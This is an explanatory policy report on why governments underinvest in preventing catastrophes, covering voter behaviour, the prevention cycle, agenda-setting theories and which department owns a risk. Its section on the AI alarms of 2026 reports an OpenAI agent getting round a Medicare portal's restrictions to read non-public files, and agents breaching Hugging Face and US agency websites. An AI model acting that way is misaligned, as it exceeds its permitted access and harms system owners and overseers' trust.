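Even voters who want prevention might have good reasons not to reward a politician who spends heavily on it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters do not know politicians' motives. The voters are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

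Voters' distrust of politicians can lead to underinvestment in prevention, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 90 of 100 politicians are honest and 10 are corrupt. The honest ones propose an expensive flood programme only if their district needs one, and nine of their districts do. All ten corrupt politicians propose one because it lets them reward friendly contractors. So 10 of the 19 politicians proposing a programme are corrupt. A voter who cannot tell them apart has reason to vote against all 19, and an honest politician who foresees this may propose a smaller programme than the district needs.

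Gilens and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Their respondents did not think the risk of corruption was an especially good reason to prefer relief, and they rewarded the imaginary governor for spending more. But respondents knew from the survey that the governor had spent the money on prevention, which removed some of the doubt the model depends on. Voters' distrust could matter more for biodefence and AI, where secrecy makes spending hard to check. If so, independent audits would be a sensible remedy, and publicity alone might do little good.

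*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) uses a formal model to show that natural disasters should affect elections even if voters are rational. A flood lets voters learn something about the incumbent that they could not have learned in a dry year, such as whether the city's pumps work. Some political scientists treat the effect of disasters on elections as proof that voters blame politicians for bad luck, but voters may instead be responding to this new information.

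Some voters may reward relief because a well-run response is evidence of competence. That explanation fits less well with Healy and Malhotra's finding that only payments to individuals won votes. If voters were judging competence, clearing debris quickly should have won votes too.

### Does living through a disaster change people's minds?

Bechtel and Mannino found that having suffered a disaster did not predict people's support for preparedness, contrary to what advocates of prevention often assume. This was true both of the experiences respondents reported and of official records of damage and injuries in their counties. Patience did predict support, but the most patient third of respondents gave preparedness only about two percentage points more of the budget than the least patient did.

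Telling people how much damage preparation can prevent had a larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparedness about $50 million of the $100 million, compared with about $44 million among people who weren't told this. The result supports giving voters figures for avoided damage, but the effect was small even though the figures implied that preparation could have prevented 93% of Katrina's cost. Governments could not honestly offer a comparable figure for AI, because nobody has measured how much damage AI safety spending prevents.

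### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argued that societies neglect rare catastrophes for different reasons from those that lead them to overuse shared resources. In a "tragedy of the commons", people damage something they share, such as a fishery, because each person gains from using more of it. They can often see the fish disappearing, and may learn to agree on limits.

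People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can remember an example, so after a plane crash they may worry too much about flying. A disaster that has never happened offers no example to remember, a problem Wiener called unavailability. Large numbers of victims also numb people. A reader may feel strongly about one named victim but is unlikely to feel a million times more strongly about a million. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts.

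Wiener concluded that the public would worry less than experts about these risks. This reverses the usual complaint that the public panics about dangers experts consider small, such as plane crashes. He also argued that the best reason to act early is that people cannot learn from experience, rather than that the probabilities are uncertain. But he warned that precautions can also carry catastrophic risks.

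The argument fits engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI better than natural pandemics, which most adults now remember. Bechtel and Mannino found that people with experience of disasters were no keener on preparedness, but this is not strong evidence against the argument. Almost all Americans have seen disasters on television, so the study could not compare people who had an example in mind with people who had none. The numbing argument is also hard to separate from a difference in values. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) cites research suggesting that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Some of those people may understand the numbers but give less weight to future generations.

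Recent AI policy is a partial exception to Wiener's argument. Britain has funded preparations for rogue AI agents without waiting for a mass-casualty disaster. Expert warnings and smaller incidents can evidently prompt a government to take some precautions.

### The prevention cycle

After a disaster that dominates the news, governments often spend heavily to prevent the next one. Spending then falls as memories fade. Researchers call this pattern the prevention cycle, and public health specialists call their version of it "panic and neglect".

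After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on New Orleans's levees and planned to finish by 1978. According to Healy and Malhotra, officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Katrina increased support for flood defences as far away as California, where experts had already warned about weak levees. In 2006, California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour.

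The same article shows how quickly interest faded. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop is evidence of fading attention, but the figures exaggerate it because the first counted people's top two choices and the second only their first. Congress had also provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control, so some residents may have turned to other concerns because they thought the problem was being fixed.

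Investment sometimes stays above its earlier level after a crisis. US domestic spending on counterterrorism rose roughly fivefold after the attacks of September 2001 and peaked at 2.2% of the federal budget in 2008. By 2017 it had fallen to 1.8%, still well above its share before the attacks. Not every disaster leads to new investment, however. Across all the counties in their study, Healy and Malhotra found no significant link between disaster damage and preparedness spending. Only the most prominent disasters seem to change national policy, and some of the spending that follows may be excessive. Healy and Malhotra suggest airline security after 2001 as a possible example.

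Part of the cycle is reasonable. A city that has to rebuild its bridges can strengthen them in the process, and a new disaster may be good evidence that the risk is higher than people thought. Construction spending should also fall once the work is finished. To distinguish sensible savings from neglect, officials can check what the country is still able to do. A completed levee protects a city for decades with moderate maintenance, but vaccines expire and laboratory staff find other jobs, so a government can lose its pandemic defences just by failing to renew a budget.

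Success can speed up the decline in support for prevention. If a government prepares for an outbreak that turns out to be mild, critics can call the preparation a waste. After the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, members of several parliaments accused their governments of overreacting. Officials can partly protect a programme from such criticism by stating beforehand its purpose, how likely the disaster is and what would count as failure.

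### What officials say about their own institutions

Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy between late 2019 and 2020. The interviewees included civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, along with people from companies and civil society groups. Nathan and Hyams grouped the responses into four themes.

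The first was **scepticism**. Interviewees from different fields thought that existing arrangements were inadequate and that governments would improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only once something had happened.

The second theme was **realism** about the obstacles. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because governments treated each emergency as a freak event. An intergovernmental official said that international civil servants responded to their member states' instructions, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies, and had little incentive to look at risk. A former government researcher put more blame on lack of time, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

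The third theme was **influence**. Interviewees thought one well-placed person could make a difference, especially before political positions had hardened. One described helping a congressional staff member change the wording of a directive slightly, which led to significant funding for ethics research. By this account, the member of Congress neither understood nor cared about the subject. Interviewees also said wording could block a proposal. A health ministry's request for "preparedness" funding may fail because the finance ministry has no standard definition of the term and cannot tell what return to expect.

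The fourth theme was **governance outside government**. Several interviewees put more hope in professional standards, research funders, investors and scientists than in new state institutions. One reason for caution is that interviewees also complained about scientists' incentives. Universities and companies reward discoveries and profits more than work on safety, and strict rules in one country may drive research to another.

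Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are. Nathan and Hyams began with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others, so people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to take part. Some participants did not work directly on catastrophic risks. People in policy jobs may also overestimate their own influence, and a story about one changed sentence leaves out the many attempts that failed. The interviews took place before governments created specialist AI institutes.

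They are still useful because they describe obstacles that surveys of voters cannot detect. A proposal can fail without any public opposition if nobody has the time or authority to take it up. Nathan and Hyams distinguish this accidental neglect, which officials can reduce within government, from problems rooted in elections or in military and economic competition. A clearer definition of preparedness might help a health ministry get funding, but it would not lead rival states to slow down an AI race.

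### Why nuclear and climate risk got more attention

Governments have neglected nuclear and climate risk less than extreme risks from biology and AI, so elections, psychology and bureaucracy don't always prevent long-term action. Five advantages probably helped nuclear and climate risk get more government action, and biology and AI have only some of them.

| Advantage | Nuclear | Climate | Biology | AI |
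|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm or measurable trend | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Rising temperatures and carbon dioxide levels | Natural pandemics, but no engineered one | Rapidly improving capabilities, but no catastrophe |
| An institution that owns the problem | International Atomic Energy Agency, since 1957 | Climate ministries and a UN secretariat | Responsibility split between health, farming, science and defence | New national institutes with limited powers |
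| Standing scientific assessment | No UN panel on the effects of nuclear war until 2025 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, since 1988 | No permanent scientific review under the weapons treaty | International AI Safety Report, since 2025 |
| Organised constituencies | Disarmament campaigns and arms control specialists | Environmental groups and clean energy companies | Public health groups and vaccine makers | Safety groups, but also powerful developers |
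| Treaties | Non-Proliferation Treaty and others | Paris Agreement and others | A complete weapons ban without routine inspection | No worldwide treaty |

**Demonstrated harm** gave nuclear policy an early start, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Climate change had no comparable single event, but scientists could show a steady rise in carbon dioxide and temperature. COVID-19 showed the harm a natural pandemic can do, but not how likely an engineered one is. Researchers can track a trend in AI by regularly testing what new models can do. However, higher test scores show greater capability, and experts disagree about how much danger comes with it.

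When one institution is responsible for a risk, its staff keep asking for money and attention after public interest fades. Responsibility for biological risks is split among many departments. A health ministry may regard a deliberate attack as a matter for the police or the army, while the police and the army may regard disease as a matter for doctors. For AI, governments have set up new institutes since Nathan and Hyams did their interviews, which is a real change.

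A **standing scientific assessment** gives officials a common set of facts. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a response to Gilens and colleagues, argues that a lack of recognised experts may be one reason for weak disaster policy. Mendelberg replied that such experts exist, pointing to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Both claims could be true, since a field can have many experts but no body that politicians routinely consult. A standing assessment cannot be essential, though, because nuclear risk became a priority decades before it had an equivalent of the climate panel.

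Organised groups with a stake in a policy can defend it between disasters. Climate policy has an unusual advantage because companies that sell solar panels or wind turbines profit from it. Vaccine makers can profit from pandemic preparedness, but few companies make money from restricting dangerous experiments, and the researchers affected may object. Discussing the dispute over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that "a lot of scientists don't want to be bothered". In AI, the companies with the most knowledge and money also have the most to lose from strict limits.

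Treaties help by creating regular meetings and obligations that outlast a government. One official interviewed thought the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks, had survived partly because policies tend to continue once they have staff and resources. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century without gaining inspectors. Treaties may also result from political attention rather than cause it.

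This comparison cannot show which advantage matters most, because it covers only four risks and there are five possible causes. The five are probably not all necessary, since AI risk recently entered national budgets without a worldwide treaty or a catastrophe.

Governments may also fail to reduce a risk even when it gets attention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set only modest goals and left out the world's biggest polluters, and the Copenhagen talks of 2009 broke down (Sekeris 2015, *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*). Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy* notes that most greenhouse gas emissions have occurred since 1980, despite intense work on solutions during that time. Nathan and Hyams point out that senior officials have long accepted climate science without acting decisively on it. Even well-informed countries have an incentive to leave the cost to others.

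Nuclear policy has a similar weakness, since inspectors do little about the weapons countries already have. Institutions for biology and AI could likewise manage only the parts of the problem on which powerful states agree.

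## Getting a risk onto the political agenda and keeping it there

Governments that have neglected a risk for years sometimes act on it within weeks. In January 2026 the White House was preparing a national AI standard that would override state laws but could tell Congress little about its contents, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). By June the president had signed an order asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Political scientists have two main theories of such sudden changes, which suggest different tactics for an official who wants to bring one about.

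### Two theories of agenda-setting

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop and criticise proposals, often for years before any politician wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes in who holds office. Policy changes when the three meet in a "policy window". Windows soon close, because attention moves elsewhere or politicians feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who put their own time and reputation into joining a waiting proposal to a new problem.

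In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that politicians can follow only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists and lobbyists, who change policy slowly and in ways that suit them. This can last for decades, until the public image of a subject changes and critics take it to a court, committee or agency that the old specialists do not control. Policy then changes a great deal in a short time. One of their main cases was American nuclear power, whose promoters lost control of policy once critics had persuaded people to think of it as dangerous rather than cheap.

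An official who accepts Kingdon's theory will keep a draft ready and watch for a policy window, while one who accepts Baumgartner and Jones's theory will try to change how people describe the risk and which institution decides about it. Both theories are easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because an analyst can nearly always find a window just before it passed. A fair test must include cases where a window seemed open but no law followed.

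### How a disaster can reduce prevention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem, an idea Thomas Birkland developed in the 1990s. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) argue in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* that a disaster can leave a country with less prevention than before, even as it makes people more worried. Advocates of prevention often assume instead that such events lead to action.

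They built a mathematical model of climate disasters in which a government divides national output among consumption, rebuilding and prevention. A disaster makes voters think that another is more likely, and they overreact to it:

rise in the danger voters perceive = (1 + *θ*) × rise that the evidence justifies

If *θ* is 1, perceived danger rises twice as much as it should after a disaster, which increases demand for prevention. But the disaster also destroys output, and rebuilding is expensive, so prevention has to compete with more urgent needs for less money. Prevention falls if the shortage of money has the larger effect.

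The two effects may also last for different lengths of time. The model's simplest version is:

change in prevention after *t* years = *a* × *p*ᵗ − *b* × *q*ᵗ

Here *a* is the initial push from public concern, *b* is the initial squeeze on resources, and *p* and *q* are the shares of each that remain after each year. Suppose the push starts at 3 units and halves every year, while the squeeze starts at 1 unit and shrinks by a tenth every year. Prevention is 2 units above normal at first and 0.6 above after one year, but slightly below normal after two. The total over all years, including the first, is a net loss of 4 units, even though the push started three times as large as the squeeze.

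A real-world example is the series of eight major storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters that year than usual. Over the next decade, the four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other Western European countries, although public concern tended to rise more where the storms had done more damage.

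Galanis and colleagues accept that this is weak evidence, because only four countries were badly hit. A count of laws is also a poor measure of effort. Finland introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990, and Denmark followed in 1992. Galanis and colleagues also review better evidence, including a study of 85 countries in which more frequent or severe hazards generally did not lead to better policies for reducing disaster risk.

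If the model is right, the most useful warning is an event, such as a near miss, that frightens people but does little damage, so the government still has the money and staff to act on it.

### Pandemic policy after COVID-19

COVID-19 was an expensive warning, costing the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* reports that the White House estimated it needed $65 billion to help prevent the next pandemic, less than half of one per cent of that cost. But the request reached Congress after the government had already borrowed heavily to get through the emergency.

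Some measures passed while attention was high. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy. In a separate act that month, it ordered the assessment of global catastrophic risks that Portman and Peters had proposed in June. Britain published its biological security strategy in June 2023. But Congress let several parts of the main American law on pandemic preparedness expire on 30 September 2023, less than five months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the emergency over.

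International agreement has taken much longer. WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They postponed an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to the WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they were aiming for May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

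Fading attention is only part of the explanation. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences of pathogens. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that poorer countries fear they would then hand over the data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. This conflict of interest would have existed in 2021 too. Kingdon's theory is more helpful in explaining why the bill moved faster than the treaty. Portman and Peters had a short bill that Congress could attach to a larger one within six months, while the treaty's negotiators began without an agreed text and needed the consent of nearly every country.

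The pandemic clearly caused these measures, most of which were explicit responses to it. The timing of AI policy in 2026 is much harder to interpret.

### The AI alarms of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers |
| 20 May | President Trump postpones signing an order on advanced AI |
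| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order on early government access to new models |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare statistics portal |
| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government |
| 12 September | Heads of leading AI companies call for more government oversight |
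| 24 September | Australians learn of the Medicare breach |
| 26–28 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, and cancels the release of a new model |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord; a senator blocks a bill for binding standards |
| 30 November | The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for international agreement on human control of AI |

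The Medicare incident began as an internal OpenAI test. The company had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines, and when the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and read non-public files. It also appears to have written files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government believes the agent saw no personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but also called the breach a warning about technology developed without safeguards. The breach almost certainly happened in June, which matches the 84-day delay before OpenAI told the government, although KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates it to 18 July.

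### Did the alarms cause the policies?

The link between Mythos and the June order is the best supported. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had been more hands-off until Anthropic unveiled the model. The order's content is also consistent with the link. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is almost entirely about computer security, and it gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models are powerful enough to count. A more general worry about AI would probably have led to some provision on biological weapons or loss of control. Giving this job to a security agency is also the kind of move to a new institution that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

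A demonstration of what Mythos could do was enough to prompt action, even though the model had not caused a disaster and the demonstration did no damage.

Political pressure then weakened the order. An early draft would have made government vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft proposed up to 90 days of voluntary access, companies wanted 14, and the final order allows up to 30. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes Trump as saying he postponed the signing in May because the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* attributes the delay to a phone call from David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, though the two accounts could both be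 true.

The Medicare breach cannot have influenced the June order, which came 16 days earlier, and it could not affect politics anywhere until it became public in September. The cluster of disclosures that month is also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because some of the apparent surge came from companies looking harder. The Hugging Face breach had led OpenAI to review its models' past activity, which is how it found the Medicare case.

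The September disclosures may have affected the White House accord, which asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that this wording followed incidents reported by three of the signatories. But by 15 September, nine days before Australians learned of the Medicare breach, House Speaker Mike Johnson was already asking Trump to summon AI leaders to the White House, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). The Hugging Face breach, the companies' own appeals and the approaching midterm elections could all have contributed. The incidents probably shaped the text, but it is unclear whether there would have been an accord without them.

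Congress passed no law, although conditions looked unusually good. The public was worried, legislators had drafted several bills and the industry was asking for oversight. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's chief of staff after the 2008 financial crisis, told AP that politicians were "pushing an open door". On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI safety board with enforceable standards. The request needed unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports. Johnson praised the companies' commitments but promised no legislation. He had already been unenthusiastic about legislation two weeks earlier, so the accord probably gave him a reason not to act rather than changing his mind.

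In Britain, Burnham made his November appeal days after a cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The attack may explain some of his urgency but not the policy, since he had already promised in September to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*). He also had a letter from the AI Security Institute, which thought that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham called the growth of interest in AI since he took office in July "unbelievable" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

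The proposal predates the 2026 incidents. Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for a global AI compact with human oversight in November 2025. Kingdon would expect an idea to spread this way, with one politician proposing it and another taking it up when a problem makes it attractive. The proposal's future depends heavily on US politics. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and a G20 agreement without the United States would leave out the country where many of the leading developers are based.

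### Preparing a proposal early

Advocates cannot choose when a risk will cause alarm, but they can have a policy draft ready. According to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the order Trump signed was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Senior advisers met on 1 June to settle their differences, and he was able to sign the order the next day.

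Early drafting takes staff time, and most drafts lead to nothing. For example, a Senate working group recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little followed. A leaked draft also gives opponents something specific to attack. People who have spent years on one measure may propose it for any problem that comes up, even when another measure would work better.

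Waiting for a window of political attention carries a different danger, because proposals that are easy to explain have an advantage when one opens. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. That month the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, concluded that an AI "kill switch" was still a metaphor rather than proven engineering, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. A law can require a shutdown mechanism before anybody knows how to build a reliable one. With earlier technical work, legislators would at least know what they could reasonably demand.

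### Security, health or economics?

Describing a risk as a matter of security brings in agencies that already have money, staff and access to ministers. This probably helps explain why the American government moved so quickly after Mythos. But it also brings secrecy. The test that decides which models the order covers is classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is any good. Security arguments can also work against regulation. Trump and Cruz both cite competition with China as a reason to be cautious about new rules.

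Framing a risk as a health issue suits natural pandemics, because voters remember one and health ministries already work together through the WHO. But it also raises the dispute over who gets vaccines. And it is less suited to engineered pathogens, because health officials may not see a deliberate attack as their job.

Economic arguments appeal to finance ministries, and comparing $65 billion in prevention spending with $16 trillion in pandemic losses is a good argument for pandemic prevention. For AI, economic arguments favour opponents of regulation, because growth and investment are visible now while the losses that regulation might prevent are hypothetical. Advocates who rely on economics may end up defending AI safety only as far as it helps companies sell AI.

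#### Does security crowd out other harms?

A common complaint about the security frame, made by TechTarget, is that governments respond quickly to cyberattacks and weapons but treat unfairness, lost jobs and the concentration of power as much less urgent. When Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, campaigners similarly warned that talk of doomsday could overshadow harms that some AI systems were already causing, according to Context's *Britain's AI Summit*.

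There is good evidence that attention is uneven. The June order does not address discrimination or employment. Yet the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment among the five most likely causes of an AI catastrophe, assuming governments and companies take pragmatic measures.

Crowding out is a stronger claim, because it means that those harms would have had more attention if politicians had worried less about security. The evidence for this is mixed. Warner clearly put one harm ahead of another when he said he had pared his bill down as far as possible and argued that Congress had to get safety right before it could deal with problems such as the effect on workers. But the declaration from the Bletchley summit covered fairness, bias and privacy as well as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Senator Josh Hawley,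 a Republican, has introduced a bipartisan bill that would track AI's effects on national security, civil liberties and jobs together. Alarm about hacking also cannot be the original reason for the lack of federal rules in the United States, because Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight in January 2025, long before Mythos.

Security risks seem to get attention first, but they don't necessarily reduce the attention given to other harms. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare the bills, hearings and staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after April 2026. Until then, a legislator worried that security will crowd out other harms could follow Hawley and put several harms in one bill, though this risks uniting the opponents of each part.

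### Cross-party sponsors and public support

Sponsors from both parties protect a measure when power changes hands. The 2022 act on catastrophic risk required an assessment, which still appeared in 2024, after Portman, the act's Republican author, had left the Senate. Public opinion may make such alliances easier. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults in New Zealand. In the survey, 66% wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60% wanted a dedicated commission or agency. Only 8–15% were opposed, and support differed little between left and right. Trust in scientists was the most consistent predictor of support.

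These survey results support the view that voters will tolerate preparation, but not that they will reward it. About a quarter of respondents were neutral or unsure, and people who support a plan may still vote on other issues, such as hospitals or house prices. The survey also took place before the AI incidents of 2026, in a country better placed than most to survive some global catastrophes.

Cross-party work is slow, and allies want concessions in return. Cruz has been negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He insists that federal standards also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Advocates may therefore have to give up existing state rules to get a federal one. But legislators from both parties have previously joined forces to defend state laws, so this concession could lose the bill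 its majority.

Elections add to the delay. In June many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms, when they might have more control over the legislation, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Waiting might produce a stronger law, but only if the issue still has the public's attention.

### Fixing attention in law

A government can also make a programme less dependent on political attention. Galanis and colleagues suggest arranging disaster finance in advance, so that rebuilding takes less money from other work, and ring-fencing budgets for prevention. Multi-year funds similarly protect spending on laboratories and specialist staff. These commitments reduce flexibility, because money set aside for one danger is not available for a worse one. A ten-year fund for pandemic influenza set up in 2015, for example, would have locked in the mistake Britain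 made before COVID-19. Expiry dates force a review, but they also let a programme end without anyone deciding to end it. A ministry can reduce both problems by reserving money for capabilities that help against many threats and setting the expiry date well away from an election.

Reporting duties are a relatively cheap way to give officials a regular occasion to raise a risk with ministers, although the reports can go unused. A duty to report AI incidents could also let the public learn of near misses that companies would rather keep quiet.

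The details of such a duty matter. Warner's bill would require developers to report most safety and security incidents to a US board within 30 days, and within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 30 to email Australia about it. If a 30-day limit ran from the date of discovery, the notification that Australia's prime minister called unacceptable would have been on time. A shorter deadline would have cut the 84-day delay by at most 30 days, and cutting it further would have required OpenAI to notice sooner what its agent had done.

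## Deciding who in government is responsible

Political attention does little good if no official is responsible for turning it into a plan. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed 300 airports in 12 European countries and disrupted travel for 7 million people. Icelandic volcanoes erupt often, but volcanic ash was missing from Britain's risk register, so no department was responsible for preparing for it. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) uses the eruption as a case study in how a government can overlook a known danger.

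### Why extreme risks fall between departments

Naming an owner solves only part of the problem, because almost every serious risk affects several departments. Before COVID-19, the health department owned the risk of a pandemic. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the Lords committee that the education department had no specific policy for one, although a pandemic was always likely to affect schools. Defence officials also found, in an exercise that combined COVID-19 with Brexit, that departments had planned separately, without working out what help they would need from one another.

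*Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) describes why departments in New Zealand and elsewhere behave this way. Daily work takes priority over slow or unfamiliar dangers. Officials know their own field best, and every department thinks its own risks are important, so none is well placed to rank all the risks.

Departmental budgets make this worse. Suppose better air filtration in public buildings costs £100 million and would prevent expected losses of £60 million in hospitals, £50 million in schools and £40 million on public transport. The government as a whole would gain £50 million, but no single department would gain enough to justify paying for the programme alone.

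### Six places to put the responsibility

| Design | Who appoints it | What it can compel | Who pays | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department | The prime minister appoints its minister | Action by its own staff, but not by other departments | Its own budget | Gaps in other departments before COVID-19 |
| Central unit | The head of government | Usually nothing, though it can take disputes to ministers | The central budget | Leaders can easily close or empty it |
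| Chief risk officer | Presumably the prime minister | Under one proposal, ministers would have to accept risks and defend their plans | The central budget | Proposed for Britain in 2021, then deferred |
| Independent statutory body | Usually ministers, under rules set by an act | Whatever the act allows, often only information | Usually a government grant | Governments can ignore its advice or repeal the act |
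| Parliamentary committee or commissioner | Usually parliament | Evidence and sometimes a public reply | Usually parliament | Several commissioners have lost their offices |
| Auditor | In Britain, the Crown after a Commons vote | Documents and explanations, but not a change of policy | Parliament | Often reports after the damage |

#### Lead departments and the centre

Witnesses to the Lords committee generally thought the system of lead departments was sound in principle. A health department already knows the hospitals, suppliers and scientists it would need in a pandemic. But it cannot order the education department to write a plan, and at the time of the inquiry neither could the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinated emergency planning. The Secretariat could arbitrate between departments and press them to act, but it did not formally audit their plans.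 Its director, Roger Hargreaves, called this approach "carrot rather than stick".

In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them (*Inquiry Recommendations*). The chair, Baroness Hallett, repeated her main reason in her 2025 *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, which was that departments other than the Cabinet Office were limited in how far they could oversee and coordinate the rest of government.

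The government kept the lead departments. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1 Report* (2025) argues that responsibility should sit with the people who know a sector best and have the means to act. But the government gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in risks with a catastrophic impact score. *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) explains that by July 2025 the Cabinet Office was co-leading work on each of these risks. The Cabinet Office had also written operational plans that set out when it would take over the response. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, other departments would look after hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them.

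This compromise keeps the experts involved, but if a plan is missing, each leader can say that the other should have written it. Officials can check for this problem by asking which minister would have to explain the gap to Parliament. If the answer is two ministers, or none, then no single minister is responsible for the risk.

#### Units close to the head of government

A central unit can settle disputes between departments if the head of government supports it, but loses most of its influence when that support ends. The British ministerial committee on threats and hazards stopped work in July 2019, about six months before COVID-19 reached the country.

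The White House has repeatedly closed and rebuilt its pandemic team. President Obama's National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence after the West African Ebola epidemic. The first Trump administration merged it with other teams in 2018, and President Biden restored it in 2021. Former officials disagree about how much the merger weakened preparations for COVID-19.

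Congress tried to make the arrangement more durable in December 2022 by passing a law that created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened in July 2023 under a director appointed by the president. By mid-2025 the second Trump administration had left it with almost no staff, and Gerald Parker, who led the White House's biosecurity work, resigned that July. The office still existed in law, but Congress cannot easily make a president staff an office or listen to its advice.

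#### A chief risk officer or an independent body

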